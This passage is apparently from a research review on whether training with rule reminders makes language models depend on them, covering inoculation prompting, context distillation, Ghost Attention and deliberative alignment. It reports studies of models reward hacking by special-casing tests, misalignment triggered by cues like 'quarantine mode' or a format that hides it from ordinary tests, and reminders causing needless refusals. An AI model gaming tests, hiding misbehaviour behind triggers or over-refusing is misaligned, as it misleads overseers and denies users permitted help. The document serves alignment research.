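| Never | $r = 3$ | 4 | 3 | 99.9% | 98% |

Training-induced dependence is therefore about 10 percentage points in the first case and 36 in the second. When a reminder works well, the model has less to learn from training.

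Stopping these runs at the same score doesn't make for quite a fair comparison, because the runs with reminders reach it in fewer steps. With equal numbers of small steps, 91% and 72% of replies are right without the reminder, and the dependence shrinks to 7 and 26 points. Much longer training would eventually close the gap, but very slowly, because both weights barely change once the reminded replies are nearly always right. In the second case, the model would need about 500 times as many steps as the run without reminders to reach 98% without the reminder.

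The exact numbers matter little, because the equal split comes from representing the reminder as a 1. If the network responded to it twice as strongly ($c = 2$), four-fifths of the improvement would depend on the reminder, and the 88% would become 69%. Real networks have billions of weights, and it is hard to predict how much of their improvement would depend on the reminder.

Training with reminders also never lowers $b$ in this model. Unreminded behaviour still improves, but by less than it could have. It gets worse in absolute terms only if something else lowers $b$, such as unreminded examples in which the assistant breaks the rule.

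### Reminders as accidental inoculation

Some developers use this effect on purpose. In inoculation prompting, they add a request for an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts so that the model shows the behaviour less when the request is absent. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, only on coding solutions that cheat by returning the one answer a visible test checks for. When every training prompt included an instruction to cheat, the model later cheated less under ordinary prompts than a model trained on the same solutions without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also wrote more correct solutions than it had before training.

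The proposed explanation is that the instruction already produces the cheating, so training has little left to change. A reminder to behave well similarly produces good replies. If the explanation is right, leaving reminders in the training data partly inoculates the model against good behaviour.

Wichers and colleagues give a formula for this. Let $T_s$ be how strongly the untrained model shows some trait under the training prompt, and $T^*$ how strongly the training replies show it. Then the formula predicts that training will change the trait under an *ordinary* prompt by

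$$k\,(T^* - T_s),$$

where $k$ is the share of the learning that carries over. The two-weight model is a special case with $k = 1/2$, if the trait is measured in log-odds: the gains of 2 and 0.5 in $b$ are half of $4 - 0$ and half of $4 - 3$.

The formula separates two causes of dependence. Learning may fail to carry over to conversations without the prompt (a low $k$), or the prompt may already produce the behaviour and leave little to learn (a high $T_s$). Wichers and colleagues estimated $k$ for traits such as brevity and optimism in GPT-4.1 mini and found it was close to 1, falling slightly for large changes. They used ratings from 0 to 100 instead of log-odds, so the value may not transfer to the two-weight model. If $k$ were 1 in that model, a reminder with no initial effect would create no dependence, but a reminder that started at $r = 3$ would still leave the unreminded rate at 73%,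 because the second cause doesn't depend on $k$.

In one of these experiments, the training prompt also suppressed a wanted trait in this way. The training replies were both empathetic and playful, and the prompt asked only for playfulness, the trait to be suppressed. The model learned little of either trait. Playful replies tend to be empathetic too, so the prompt already produced much of the empathy that training was supposed to teach. When the replies were instead playful and brief and the prompt asked for brevity, the model learned almost as much playfulness as it did under a neutral prompt.

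Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually suppressed it better afterwards. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the model couldn't yet follow instructions, and none of the prompts drew out the behaviour. If good behaviour works the same way, the reminders that help most in a live conversation would create the most dependence when left in the training data.

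### When a fixed prompt disappears

When an instruction is identical in every training example, even traits it doesn't mention may become conditional on it. Researchers call this conditionalisation. In early 2026, researchers tested for it in seven inoculation setups adapted from earlier work. In one, the training replies were in French and in capital letters. French was the wanted trait, and the training prompt asked for capitals.

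When training used a single fixed prompt, both traits almost disappeared once that prompt was removed. The prompt had never asked for French, so the model had probably learned to write in French when it saw that prompt. The same thing happened to a poetic style in a second pair of traits. When the researchers instead used many rephrasings of the training prompt, the wanted traits returned and the unwanted ones stayed suppressed. In most of the other setups, rephrasing also brought back some of the unwanted trait.

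The researchers also tried irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus. In several setups, these reduced how much of the training carried over to other prompts. The clear exception was a setup with maths answers in Spanish and capitals. There, both traits carried over to ordinary chat questions better after training with irrelevant prompts than after training with a normal prompt. A fixed instruction to use one of the traits still suppressed both.

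So a constant piece of text doesn't always become a condition. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions, such as not to write any C# code, did much less to suppress cheating than instructions to cheat. Behaviour seems to depend more on the text when the text asks for that behaviour, as a reminder does. But these experiments are small. The seven-setup comparison used one training run per data point, and results in one coding setup were inconclusive.

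Rephrasing reminders may not be enough to keep a model from depending on them. Models trained with varied system prompts still behaved somewhat differently when tested with no system prompt, perhaps because the markers around a system message had become a cue. A developer who paraphrases every reminder but always puts it inside the same tags could have the same problem.

### A model that lost its web addresses

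Removing an always-present cue can also damage a model's general abilities. The evidence comes from pre-training, the main training run on large amounts of text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) began each document with the web address of its source, such as en.wikipedia.org. They excluded the addresses from the loss, as developers usually do with reminders. The models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. The table shows their accuracy, in per cent, on tests without addresses.

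| Addresses in training | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | CommonsenseQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 42.7 | 64.8 | 55.7 |
| Always | 28.8 | 37.2 | 50.3 |
| On 90% of documents, mixed throughout | 43.1 | 63.7 | 56.4 |
| For the first 90% of training only | 44.1 | 63.8 | 56.7 |

The difference between the first two rows is the training-induced dependence, which is 13.9 points for ARC-Challenge. Most ARC-Challenge questions have four options, so a score of 28.8% is barely better than guessing. Gao and colleagues trained each model once, but when they repeated the last tenth of ordinary training on different data, ARC-Challenge scores varied by only about 0.4 points.

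The damage varied by task. Scores fell by only 1.4 points on a test of physical common sense and rose by 5.8 on a test of resistance to popular misconceptions. The average alone would make the damage on some tasks look much smaller than it was. Gao and colleagues don't report how the always-tagged model scored with addresses, so we can't tell from the table how much of the missing ability the addresses would have restored.

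Removing the addresses for the last 10% of training, called a cooldown, fixed the problem. A 20% cooldown worked about equally well, and a 30% cooldown was slightly worse. Mixing in 10% of documents without addresses from the start worked nearly as well, so the order seems to matter less than including some of these documents.

The two-weight model shows why a small share of unreminded examples can be enough. The model that ended at $b = 0.5$ and $r = 3.5$ fails on 38% of unreminded examples but only 2% of reminded ones, and each example moves $b$ in proportion to the model's chance of failing on it. If a tenth of the examples have no reminder, that tenth moves $b$ more than twice as much as all the others combined.

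The cooldown didn't stop the model from responding to web addresses. When Gao and colleagues added a made-up address suited to each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com, the model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The same addresses added only 0.1 points for the model trained without addresses. In principle, a model can benefit from a cue without needing it, which is what most developers would want from reminders.

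The analogy with reminders is loose in other ways. These models were learning language and facts from scratch, and the cue identified the source of a text. A finished chat model already has well-established habits, and fine-tuning it uses far less data. Still, the experiment shows that a cue can create serious dependence even when the model is never trained to write it, so masking reminders out of the loss isn't a safeguard.

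### When the cue says which rule applies

Adding examples without the cue doesn't always fix the problem. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this with artificial languages, which allowed exact control over what a tag revealed. Each string's grammar depended on five choices between two sets of rules, giving 32 possible grammars. A tag before the string revealed none, one, three or all five choices.

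In the runs with tags, half of the training strings had blank placeholders instead of tags, which also kept the length constant. The researchers then gave each model the start of a new, untagged string and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically.

| Choices revealed by the tag | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
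| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models trained with detailed tags almost always failed when given only five symbols, but when given 25, they did at least as well as the model trained without tags.

To complete an untagged string $x$, a model has to work out which grammar $j$ produced it and then continue in that grammar. The probability of a completion $y$ is

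$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\,p(j \mid x).$$

A tag identifies the grammar, $j$, so tagged examples give the model practice at continuing in a known grammar, $p(y \mid x, j)$, but not at identifying the grammar from the opening symbols, $p(j \mid x)$. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by trying to read the grammar from the models' internal activity. In models trained with detailed tags, they did little better than chance after five symbols. With more opening symbols, the grammar is easier to identify and the lack of practice matters less.

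Average prediction error on untagged text was almost the same for all the models, so a developer who tracked only that metric would have missed the failure.

Whether this applies to a reminder depends on the rule. A rule such as "be honest" always applies, so the model doesn't have to identify when to follow it. But some reminders appear only when they are relevant. OpenDev, for example, adds one when the software detects that the agent has left work unfinished. Because the reminder also signals that the rule applies now, a model trained on such sessions would get less practice at noticing the problem than at responding to it. By analogy with the grammars, it would be most likely to fail when the conversation contains few other signs of the problem. No one has tested this with reminders, and the grammar models were tiny.

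Some researchers had already set out to make good behaviour depend on a tag. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues pre-trained models on text labelled with quality scores from a reward model, a separate model that estimates what people would prefer. A user could then ask for better text by supplying a high score. According to Higuchi and colleagues, this training reduced toxic output even when the prompt contained no score, so the improvement didn't depend entirely on the label. But the labels marked bad text as well as good, so the model could learn the difference between them. A reminder that appears in every good example gives the model nothing to compare.

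### The mirror case: bad behaviour tied to cues

Researchers have studied cue-dependent *bad* behaviour more closely. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that mixing the bad examples with ordinary helpful conversations often hides this problem without preventing it.

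Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on different mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. With ordinary prompts, less than 0.4% of the models' answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With a system prompt to format answers as Python strings, which resemble the code in the training data, the rate was 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%.

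Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training changes a model's general tendencies ($b$) and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts ($r$). However, their mixed data doesn't closely match training with reminders. In their data, coding prompts had bad replies and ordinary prompts had good ones, so the examples taught the model to behave differently in the two contexts. If every example has a reminder, the data doesn't show how the model should behave without one.

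Their experiments with inoculation prompts bear more directly on this question. In one, a small part of the training data was personal questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 later gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the training questions. The researchers then trained ten models with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without that prompt, seven of them gave the name Hitler at most 1% of the time. With it, the nine models where inoculation had worked gave the name nearly 100% of the time, far more often than the model trained without inoculation.

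Other prompts could also trigger the behaviour, including one that told the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters. If text similar to a reminder triggers good behaviour as readily, tests could underestimate how much a model depends on reminders. A test conversation meant to contain no reminder might still have a system prompt that states the rule in similar words, and that could be enough to trigger the good behaviour.

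Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers reduced the problem. Under the training prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned after it trained on wrong answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% after it trained on wrong answers from another model. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the misalignment rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

Neither result necessarily supports using reminders in training. If a model already writes the training replies when it sees the prompt, training on them changes its behaviour little, with or without the prompt. That helps a developer who wants to keep the model from learning something bad. But teaching good behaviour requires raising $b$, and training on replies that the model already writes when reminded may not raise it much.

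### Evidence that wanted traits can survive

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found that some wanted traits didn't depend on the cue. They added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave unsafely in the context the token names, but behave normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in every system prompt. Most versions of the advice also had a harmless style, such as German or Shakespearean English.

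When tested without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but hadn't read the documents. The harmless styles carried over at least partly. In a reinforcement learning version, the model's ability to follow precise formatting instructions improved about as much without the token as with it.

A wanted behaviour can therefore survive the removal of a cue that was present throughout fine-tuning. But the token's documents contained no instruction to use German or careful formatting, while a reminder is an instruction to produce exactly the behaviour the developer wants to keep. On Wichers and colleagues' account, a model learns a behaviour least when it is instructed to produce it.

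The comparison model's system prompts contained the name of the special context, but without the documents the name meant nothing to the model. Training with these prompts didn't reduce misalignment when they were absent. This is further evidence that constant text with no relevant meaning often doesn't become a condition for a model's behaviour. However, the prompts varied in wording, which may have weakened any link between them and the behaviour.

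In the model that had read the documents, system prompts without the special token could also increase risky advice. Saying the model was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate from 21% to 51%, while "sandbox" and "simulation" raised it to 38% and 43%. None of these prompts had any effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice. The method was also hard to reproduce at other model sizes and gave little consistent benefit in a 30-billion-parameter model.

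Bad behaviour may also be easier to make dependent on a cue than good behaviour, because the models in these studies behaved well before fine-tuning. The bad behaviour was an exception to what they already did, and the cue showed where the exception applied. With a rule such as honesty, the good behaviour is the established one. If $b$ is already 3 before any training with reminders, the model follows the rule 95% of the time without a reminder. If it would otherwise have reached 98%, reminders that prevent any further learning make it miss only 3 percentage points.

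On this account, a model should depend most on the reminder for behaviour that is new to it or goes against its usual style, such as an unusual persona or a product's formatting rules. Removing the reminder should weaken established safety behaviour less in ordinary conversations, but a small difference in $b$ can still matter when a long conversation pushes the model towards bad behaviour.

### Does the reminder have to be recent?

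This evidence supports the idea that a model can come to need a cue somewhere in its context, but it doesn't show that a model can come to need one nearby, which is the more specific worry about reminders in long conversations. The web addresses, grammar tags and system prompts came at the start of the text, often far from its end, and almost all the tests asked for a single reply.

Adding a third weight to the toy model shows how this could happen. Let $u$ be the extra effect of a reminder that comes just before the reply, so the log-odds of following the rule are $b + r + u$ with a recent reminder, $b + r$ with a distant one and $b$ with none. If every training reply comes straight after a reminder, the three weights rise together. Starting from 0, each reaches 1.33 when the total is 4. The model then follows the rule 98% of the time just after a reminder, 94% with a distant reminder and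 79% with none. With only two weights, the figure for no reminder was 88%, which again shows how much these numbers depend on how the cue is represented.

The spacing of the reminders would change this. Suppose a training conversation has a reminder every ten turns, every reply follows the rule, and every reply counts toward the loss. After the first reminder, nine out of ten replies come when the latest reminder is at least one turn old. These replies raise $b$ and $r$ but not $u$, so the model gets plenty of practice at following the rule without a fresh reminder. It gets much less practice with no reminder at all, because only the replies before the first reminder are of that kind. Spaced reminders might therefore create a need for some reminder in the context without creating much need for a recent one. Putting a reminder before every reply, or training only on the replies that come straight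 after one, would be more likely to create both needs.

This argument comes from a toy model. A limited search of papers published since June 2025 found no experiment that tests it by varying the number or spacing of reminders in training and then removing them.

A direct test would be to train several copies of one model on the same conversations and replies. One copy would see no reminders, one a single early reminder, one a reminder every ten turns, and one a reminder before every reply. Researchers would then test each copy with a recent reminder, a distant one and none. If training can create a need for recent reminders, the behaviour of the copy that saw one before every reply should worsen more than that of the others as the reminder moves further away.

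## What do models learn when the reminder is removed from the training examples?

A developer can use reminders to get good replies, then delete the reminders before training on those replies. The model then has to produce the replies without the reminders, so in the two-weight model training changes only the general tendency $b$. Several training methods work this way, but they differ in how much of the instruction they delete and where the replies come from.

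### Copying a prompt into the weights

Researchers developed context distillation partly to save space in a model's context window. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* describes a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt improved the models' behaviour but took up most of their 8,192-token context window, so the researchers trained a model to behave as if it had just read the prompt.

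Let $p_0$ be the original model, which acts as the teacher and sees the context $c$, and let $p_\theta$ be the student, which doesn't. Training minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(y\mid x,c)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x,c)}\big[\log p_0(y\mid x,c) - \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term in the brackets doesn't depend on the student, so minimising the expression means making the student more likely to produce the teacher's replies without being given $c$. A developer who generates replies with reminders, deletes the reminders and fine-tunes as usual is approximately doing context distillation.

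The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many but not all of the tests. People who chatted with both seemed to find the distilled ones slightly worse.

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) tried the method on task instructions. Their teacher saw a description of the task and four worked examples, while the student saw only the input. Distillation raised the student's average score over ten tasks from 9.0 to 34.7, closing about three-quarters of the gap to the teacher's 43.4. The score measures word overlap with a reference answer.

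Another experiment by Snell and colleagues shows how a student can learn the wrong cue. They trained the student to do one of four tasks depending on a number in its input. At first, each number appeared with only one kind of text. With the correct number, the student did the right task 68% of the time. With the wrong number, it still did the task that usually went with the text 61% of the time, so it had mostly learned to recognise the text. When they mixed all the kinds of text under every number, the 61% fell to 16% and the 68% rose to 70%.

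Deleting the reminder from the training examples stops the model from relying on it, but the model can still rely on other features the examples share. If every distilled example is a short customer-service chat, the model may learn to follow the rule only in short customer-service chats.

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) define internalisation as requiring the student to match the teacher over many different queries, because training on a single query risks overfitting. They call safety and alignment prompts prime candidates for internalisation, since these prompts otherwise have to stay in the context whenever the model is in use.

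Their own method replaces the training run with a second network that reads a text and produces a small set of weight changes in under a second. On one reading test, a model with these changes reached 82.5% of the score it got with the text in its prompt. If this worked for rules, a developer could change an internalised rule almost as quickly as they could edit a reminder. But the main experiments tested models' ability to recall information from documents, which is a different skill from following an instruction without a reminder.

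### Letting the student write its own answers

In the original method, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. It learns how to continue a reply that began well, but in use it has to continue its own replies, including ones that began badly. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. On-policy context distillation, the method that Ye and colleagues developed, avoids it in three steps:

1. The student answers a prompt without seeing the context.
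2. The teacher, which does see the context, goes through the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher. The student now comes first inside the divergence, whereas the teacher came first in the original method.

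The order of the teacher and student in the divergence matters for rules. Suppose that at some point in a reply, the student would break a rule 30% of the time and the teacher 1% of the time. Counting only whether the rule is broken, the divergence is 0.31 with the teacher first and 0.78 with the student first. If the teacher's rate drops to 0.1%, the divergence rises to only 0.35 with the teacher first, but to 1.46 with the student first. Putting the student first suits prohibitions because it heavily penalises the student for doing things the teacher almost never does.

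Ye and colleagues distilled two kinds of system prompt, one for answering medical questions and one for recognising hateful or offensive messages, which they call the safety task. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The prompt was in context at test time only for the results in the second column of figures.

| Model and task | No prompt | Prompt in context | Trained on teacher's answers | Trained on own answers |
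|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

With 500 test questions per task, the smaller differences between the last two columns could be chance. On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities. When Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt into a smaller model, its medical accuracy was about 4 points higher with on-policy training than with the older method. They also found that updating the teacher along with the student gave worse results than keeping it frozen, and sometimes made training diverge.

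In every row, the students did better without the prompt than the original model did with it. Internalising the prompt would not explain all of that gain. The students had also practised on similar questions, which can help for reasons unrelated to the prompt's content.

In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with on-policy distillation, varying what the teacher was given. The student's average accuracy on competition problems rose by 10.6 points when the teacher was given a correct solution, and by 17.5 points when it was given only an instruction to be brief. An instruction to commit to a single approach raised accuracy by 16.9 points, and one to question every step raised it by just 1.7. The two most helpful instructions also made the teacher's next-token predictions much more certain,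 and Hao and colleagues suspect that this certainty accounts for much of the improvement.

A developer who distils a reminder to be honest should therefore measure honesty. A higher general score could come from a change in style.

### Behaviour the student never produces

On-policy training can do little for tasks a model never gets right, and this weakness matters for reminders. Hao and colleagues sorted maths problems by how often a model solved them in 128 attempts. On-policy distillation worked better than training on the teacher's answers for problems the model already solved more than 60% of the time. It barely helped with problems the model had never solved, even though the teacher's extra context was clearly useful and training on the teacher's answers produced large gains.

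They explain this with a second experiment, in which a model had to learn invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour". The answers were 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens long. A student that trained on the teacher's text learned answers of all four lengths quickly, but one that trained on its own text learned the shortest first and the longest last. In the second case, the teacher can only give feedback on what the student writes, so its feedback on the fifth token is of little use until the student gets the first four right.

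On-policy distillation should therefore work well for a rule that the model already follows most of the time. It should work less well for an unusual persona or an unfamiliar format. These are also the behaviours most likely to come to depend on a reminder left in the training data.

Hao and colleagues instead have the teacher rewrite only the part that went wrong. The student reviews its own attempt, finds the faulty passage and writes a hint about it. The teacher sees the hint and rewrites that passage, continuing from the student's text up to that point. The student then trains on the new passage without the hint. This method beat the strongest competing methods by 5.65% on maths and by 5.60% and 7.46% on two agent tasks, though the agent results come from a single training run per method.

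The same approach could use sessions like OpenDev's, in which a reminder arrives just after an agent makes a mistake. A developer could go back to just before the mistake, generate a better step with the reminder in the model's context, and train on that step with the reminder deleted. Hao and colleagues tested task performance, so we can only guess whether this would also improve rule-following.

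### Ghost Attention, with three turns

The methods described so far delete the whole context, but Meta's Ghost Attention keeps the first copy of an instruction and deletes the repetitions. Meta developed it because early versions of Llama 2-Chat tended to stop following an instruction after a few turns.

Take a conversation with three user messages, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, and two replies, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Let $i$ be an instruction such as "Act as Napoleon".

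1. Attach the instruction to every user message, giving $i{+}u_1,\ a_1,\ i{+}u_2,\ a_2,\ i{+}u_3$.
2. Have the current chat model write the third reply, $a_3$, with a fresh copy of the instruction just above it.
3. Delete the instruction from every message except the first, giving $i{+}u_1,\ a_1,\ u_2,\ a_2,\ u_3,\ a_3$.
4. Fine-tune on the result, with the loss computed only on $a_3$.

Repeating the instruction makes the model likely to write the third reply as Napoleon. In the training example, however, the instruction appears only once, two turns earlier, so the model learns to follow it without a reminder. Because of step 3, the same reminders have the opposite effect from the feared dependence on them.

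Step 4 is needed because of the earlier replies. Meta's short description suggests that $a_1$ and $a_2$ come from the original conversation and may ignore the instruction. If they counted toward the loss, the model would learn to ignore the Napoleon instruction twice before following it. With those replies masked, the model practices returning to a distant rule after two replies that broke it. This is useful because bad earlier replies strongly affected the models in the VerIFY experiments.

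Half the time, Meta also shortened the instruction for training, for instance to "Figure: Napoleon". That should make the model less dependent on particular wording.

Meta reports that the method kept the model consistent for more than 20 turns. Human evaluators scored whether the model could still refer to its assigned public figure or hobby:

| Turn | Without Ghost Attention | With Ghost Attention |
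|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

The difference is very large, but the test measured only whether the model remembered its role. The evaluators asked directly about the assigned attribute, with questions such as "What is your name?" A model could answer these correctly and still not write like Napoleon in its other replies. Both kinds of attribute had appeared in training. No conversation was longer than about 4,000 tokens, and Meta doesn't say how many there were.

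Meta gives only two examples of the model following instructions unlike those in training. In one, it wrote every answer as a haiku, and in the other, it kept every answer to a single sentence. Meta also includes a figure of one conversation in which the instruction was to act as Oscar Wilde, and attention to that instruction stayed higher in the trained model. This fits the attention explanation of drift, but one figure can't establish it.

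Full context distillation of "Act as Napoleon" would make a model act as Napoleon with every user. Ghost Attention instead teaches the more general habit of continuing to follow an instruction after reading it once, which is what a developer wants for personas and product rules. It is less useful for honesty, which should hold even when no instruction is present.

### A model that reminds itself

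Deliberative alignment removes the policy from the context and teaches the model to write relevant parts of it in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used it on its o-series reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety policy in the system prompt, then have the model reason about a request and answer it.
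3. Delete the system prompt but keep the request, the reasoning and the answer. A reward model that can see the policy filters the examples.
4. Fine-tune on the remaining examples, then use the same reward model for reinforcement learning.

The reasoning in these examples refers to the policy and counts toward the loss, so the model learns to write the rule, in effect producing its own reminder. Ordinary reminders are masked from the loss, so the model reads them without learning to write them. Because the model writes the rule right before its answer, even a model that needs a recent reminder would have one, however long the conversation.

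In OpenAI's example, a user with a porn site sends o1 an encoded request for a payment method that the police can't trace, and tells it not to reveal the decoded message. Without being shown OpenAI's policy in the conversation, the model decodes the request, works out that the policy forbids helping someone evade the police, and refuses.

The weak point is now recall. If the model recalls the rule with probability $q$, it follows the rule with probability

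$$q\,P_{\text{recalled}} + (1-q)\,P_{\text{not recalled}}.$$

As an invented example, suppose the model obeys the rule 98% of the time when it recalls it and 70% of the time when it doesn't. If it recalls the rule 95% of the time, it obeys 96.6% of the time overall. If a long conversation or a shortened chain of thought lowers recall to 60%, it obeys 86.8% of the time. The model may therefore still depend on reminding itself of the rule, even though it no longer needs the developer's reminder.

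OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards better than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in too many ways to tell how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment, let alone from deleting the policy from the training examples.

### Unsafe answers that survive

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (April 2026) applied this training to six small student models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, using reasoning models with up to 70 billion as teachers. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers to some harmful requests, both after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Many of the unsafe answers came with the kind of reasoning the students had learned, so writing out that reasoning didn't guarantee a safe answer.

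The failures were often inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had first produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one in more than half of the samples.

The researchers also compared each student with the same model before training. In their main example, the two versions' internal activity was more similar on unsafe answers than on safe ones. They conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model. A more cautious reading is that training changed the model least where it still answered unsafely, which is almost true by definition.

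The pattern was still useful. Choosing whichever of eight answers the two versions differed on most reduced successful attacks by an average of 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three benchmarks, but also somewhat reduced general ability. Further reductions of 21.9% to 48.0% were possible after reinforcement learning. These failures may be more common than in OpenAI's own products, because the students were small and usually learned from a different model, whereas OpenAI's method can use the same model as teacher and student. But they show that a model can learn to produce the right reasoning without reliably losing its old behaviour.

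### Traces of the deleted prompt

Replies generated with a prompt still reflect its influence after the prompt is deleted from the training examples. Context distillation relies on this, but the influence can also transfer things the developer tried to filter out, as Azarbal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They used the term re-contextualization for generating replies under one prompt and training on them under another.

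Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems, each with one incorrect test case. They instructed the model in a system prompt to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution", and it cheated 28% of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, checking suspicious ones by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the model on these with the cheating prompt deleted.

After the model was trained on honest solutions with the prompt removed, it cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When it was trained on the same solutions with the prompt left in, it cheated less.

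The model probably learned this from the reasoning in the examples, which wasn't filtered. Half of the honest examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. With the prompt removed, the model learned to focus on tests without being asked. Azarbal and colleagues didn't train on the solutions without the reasoning, which would have been the obvious way to test this explanation.

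Training other models on the same data increased cheating in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In every model, though, deleting the prompt from the training examples led to more cheating than keeping it. The experiment covers one small coding dataset and a multiple-choice version of it, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how common it is.

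The same mechanism could help when the reminder is a good one. Replies written just after a reminder to be honest may contain more careful reasoning than the rule strictly requires, and a model trained on those replies without the reminder may learn to reason that carefully. Deliberative alignment depends on a similar mechanism.

But the model would also learn the reminder's side effects. In the SafeRemind experiments, safety reminders made a model refuse many more harmless questions. If a developer distilled that behaviour, the model would learn to refuse too much even without the reminder, so deleting the reminder would no longer fix the problem. Filtering out the needless refusals would help, but the cheating experiment suggests that the remaining answers could still contain overly suspicious reasoning.

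Replies can also mention the reminder ("As you've asked me to keep this short..."). If the reminder is removed but these phrases stay in the data, the model may learn to refer to instructions that users never gave.

### The part of the worry that remains

If no training example contains a reminder, the model can't learn from those examples to behave well only after one. Removing the reminders therefore addresses the most direct form of the worry. It also has little downside, because the developer can still use as many reminders as necessary to generate the replies.

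Removing the reminder from the training examples doesn't make the model indifferent to reminders. A chat model that responded to them before training may continue to, and the gap between its behaviour with and without a reminder may persist even if its unreminded behaviour is much better. Wang and colleagues also found that putting a distilled context back in the prompt did harm in 8 of the 14 configurations they tested.

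Deleting the reminder also doesn't prepare a model for conversations much longer than those it trained on. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, answers to the medical and safety questions had at most 512 tokens, and the games lasted up to five rounds. A student could match its teacher perfectly at those lengths and still drift by turn 100, especially if the teacher would have drifted too.

None of these studies compares training with a reminder of a good rule to training with that reminder deleted. Azarbal and colleagues made this kind of comparison, using the same replies, but their prompt encouraged cheating. Meta compared training with and without Ghost Attention, and Ye and colleagues compared two ways of training without the prompt. Any team that uses reminders to generate its training data already has both versions of the data needed for the missing comparison.

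## Does training change how the reminder itself works afterwards?

Training can weaken a reminder, and can even leave a model behaving worse with the reminder than without it. Researchers have seen this happen both when they left the reminder in the training examples and when they deleted it. Neither result means that the model has come to need the reminder.

### A safety prompt in maths training

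In 2024, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* reported the results of fine-tuning copies of Llama 2 7B Chat on school maths problems with three prompt formats. The first was a plain chat template. The second included Meta's recommended safety prompt in every example, which tells the model to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. The third put a self-reminder around each problem.

The researchers then sent each model 400 harmful requests. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave each model's answers the highest harm rating. The figures for fine-tuned models are averages over three training runs.

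| Training | Tested with plain template | Tested with safety prompt | Tested with self-reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 0% | – |
| Maths, plain template | 11.00% | 1.08% | 0.17% |
| Maths, safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% | 6.92% |
| Maths, self-reminder | 12.42% | 10.08% | 21.50% |

Maths training made the model less safe under the plain template. Adding the safety prompt after training restored most of the lost safety, as long as the training examples hadn't included the prompt. When the examples did include it, the model gave harmful answers to 18% of requests with the prompt and 7% without it.

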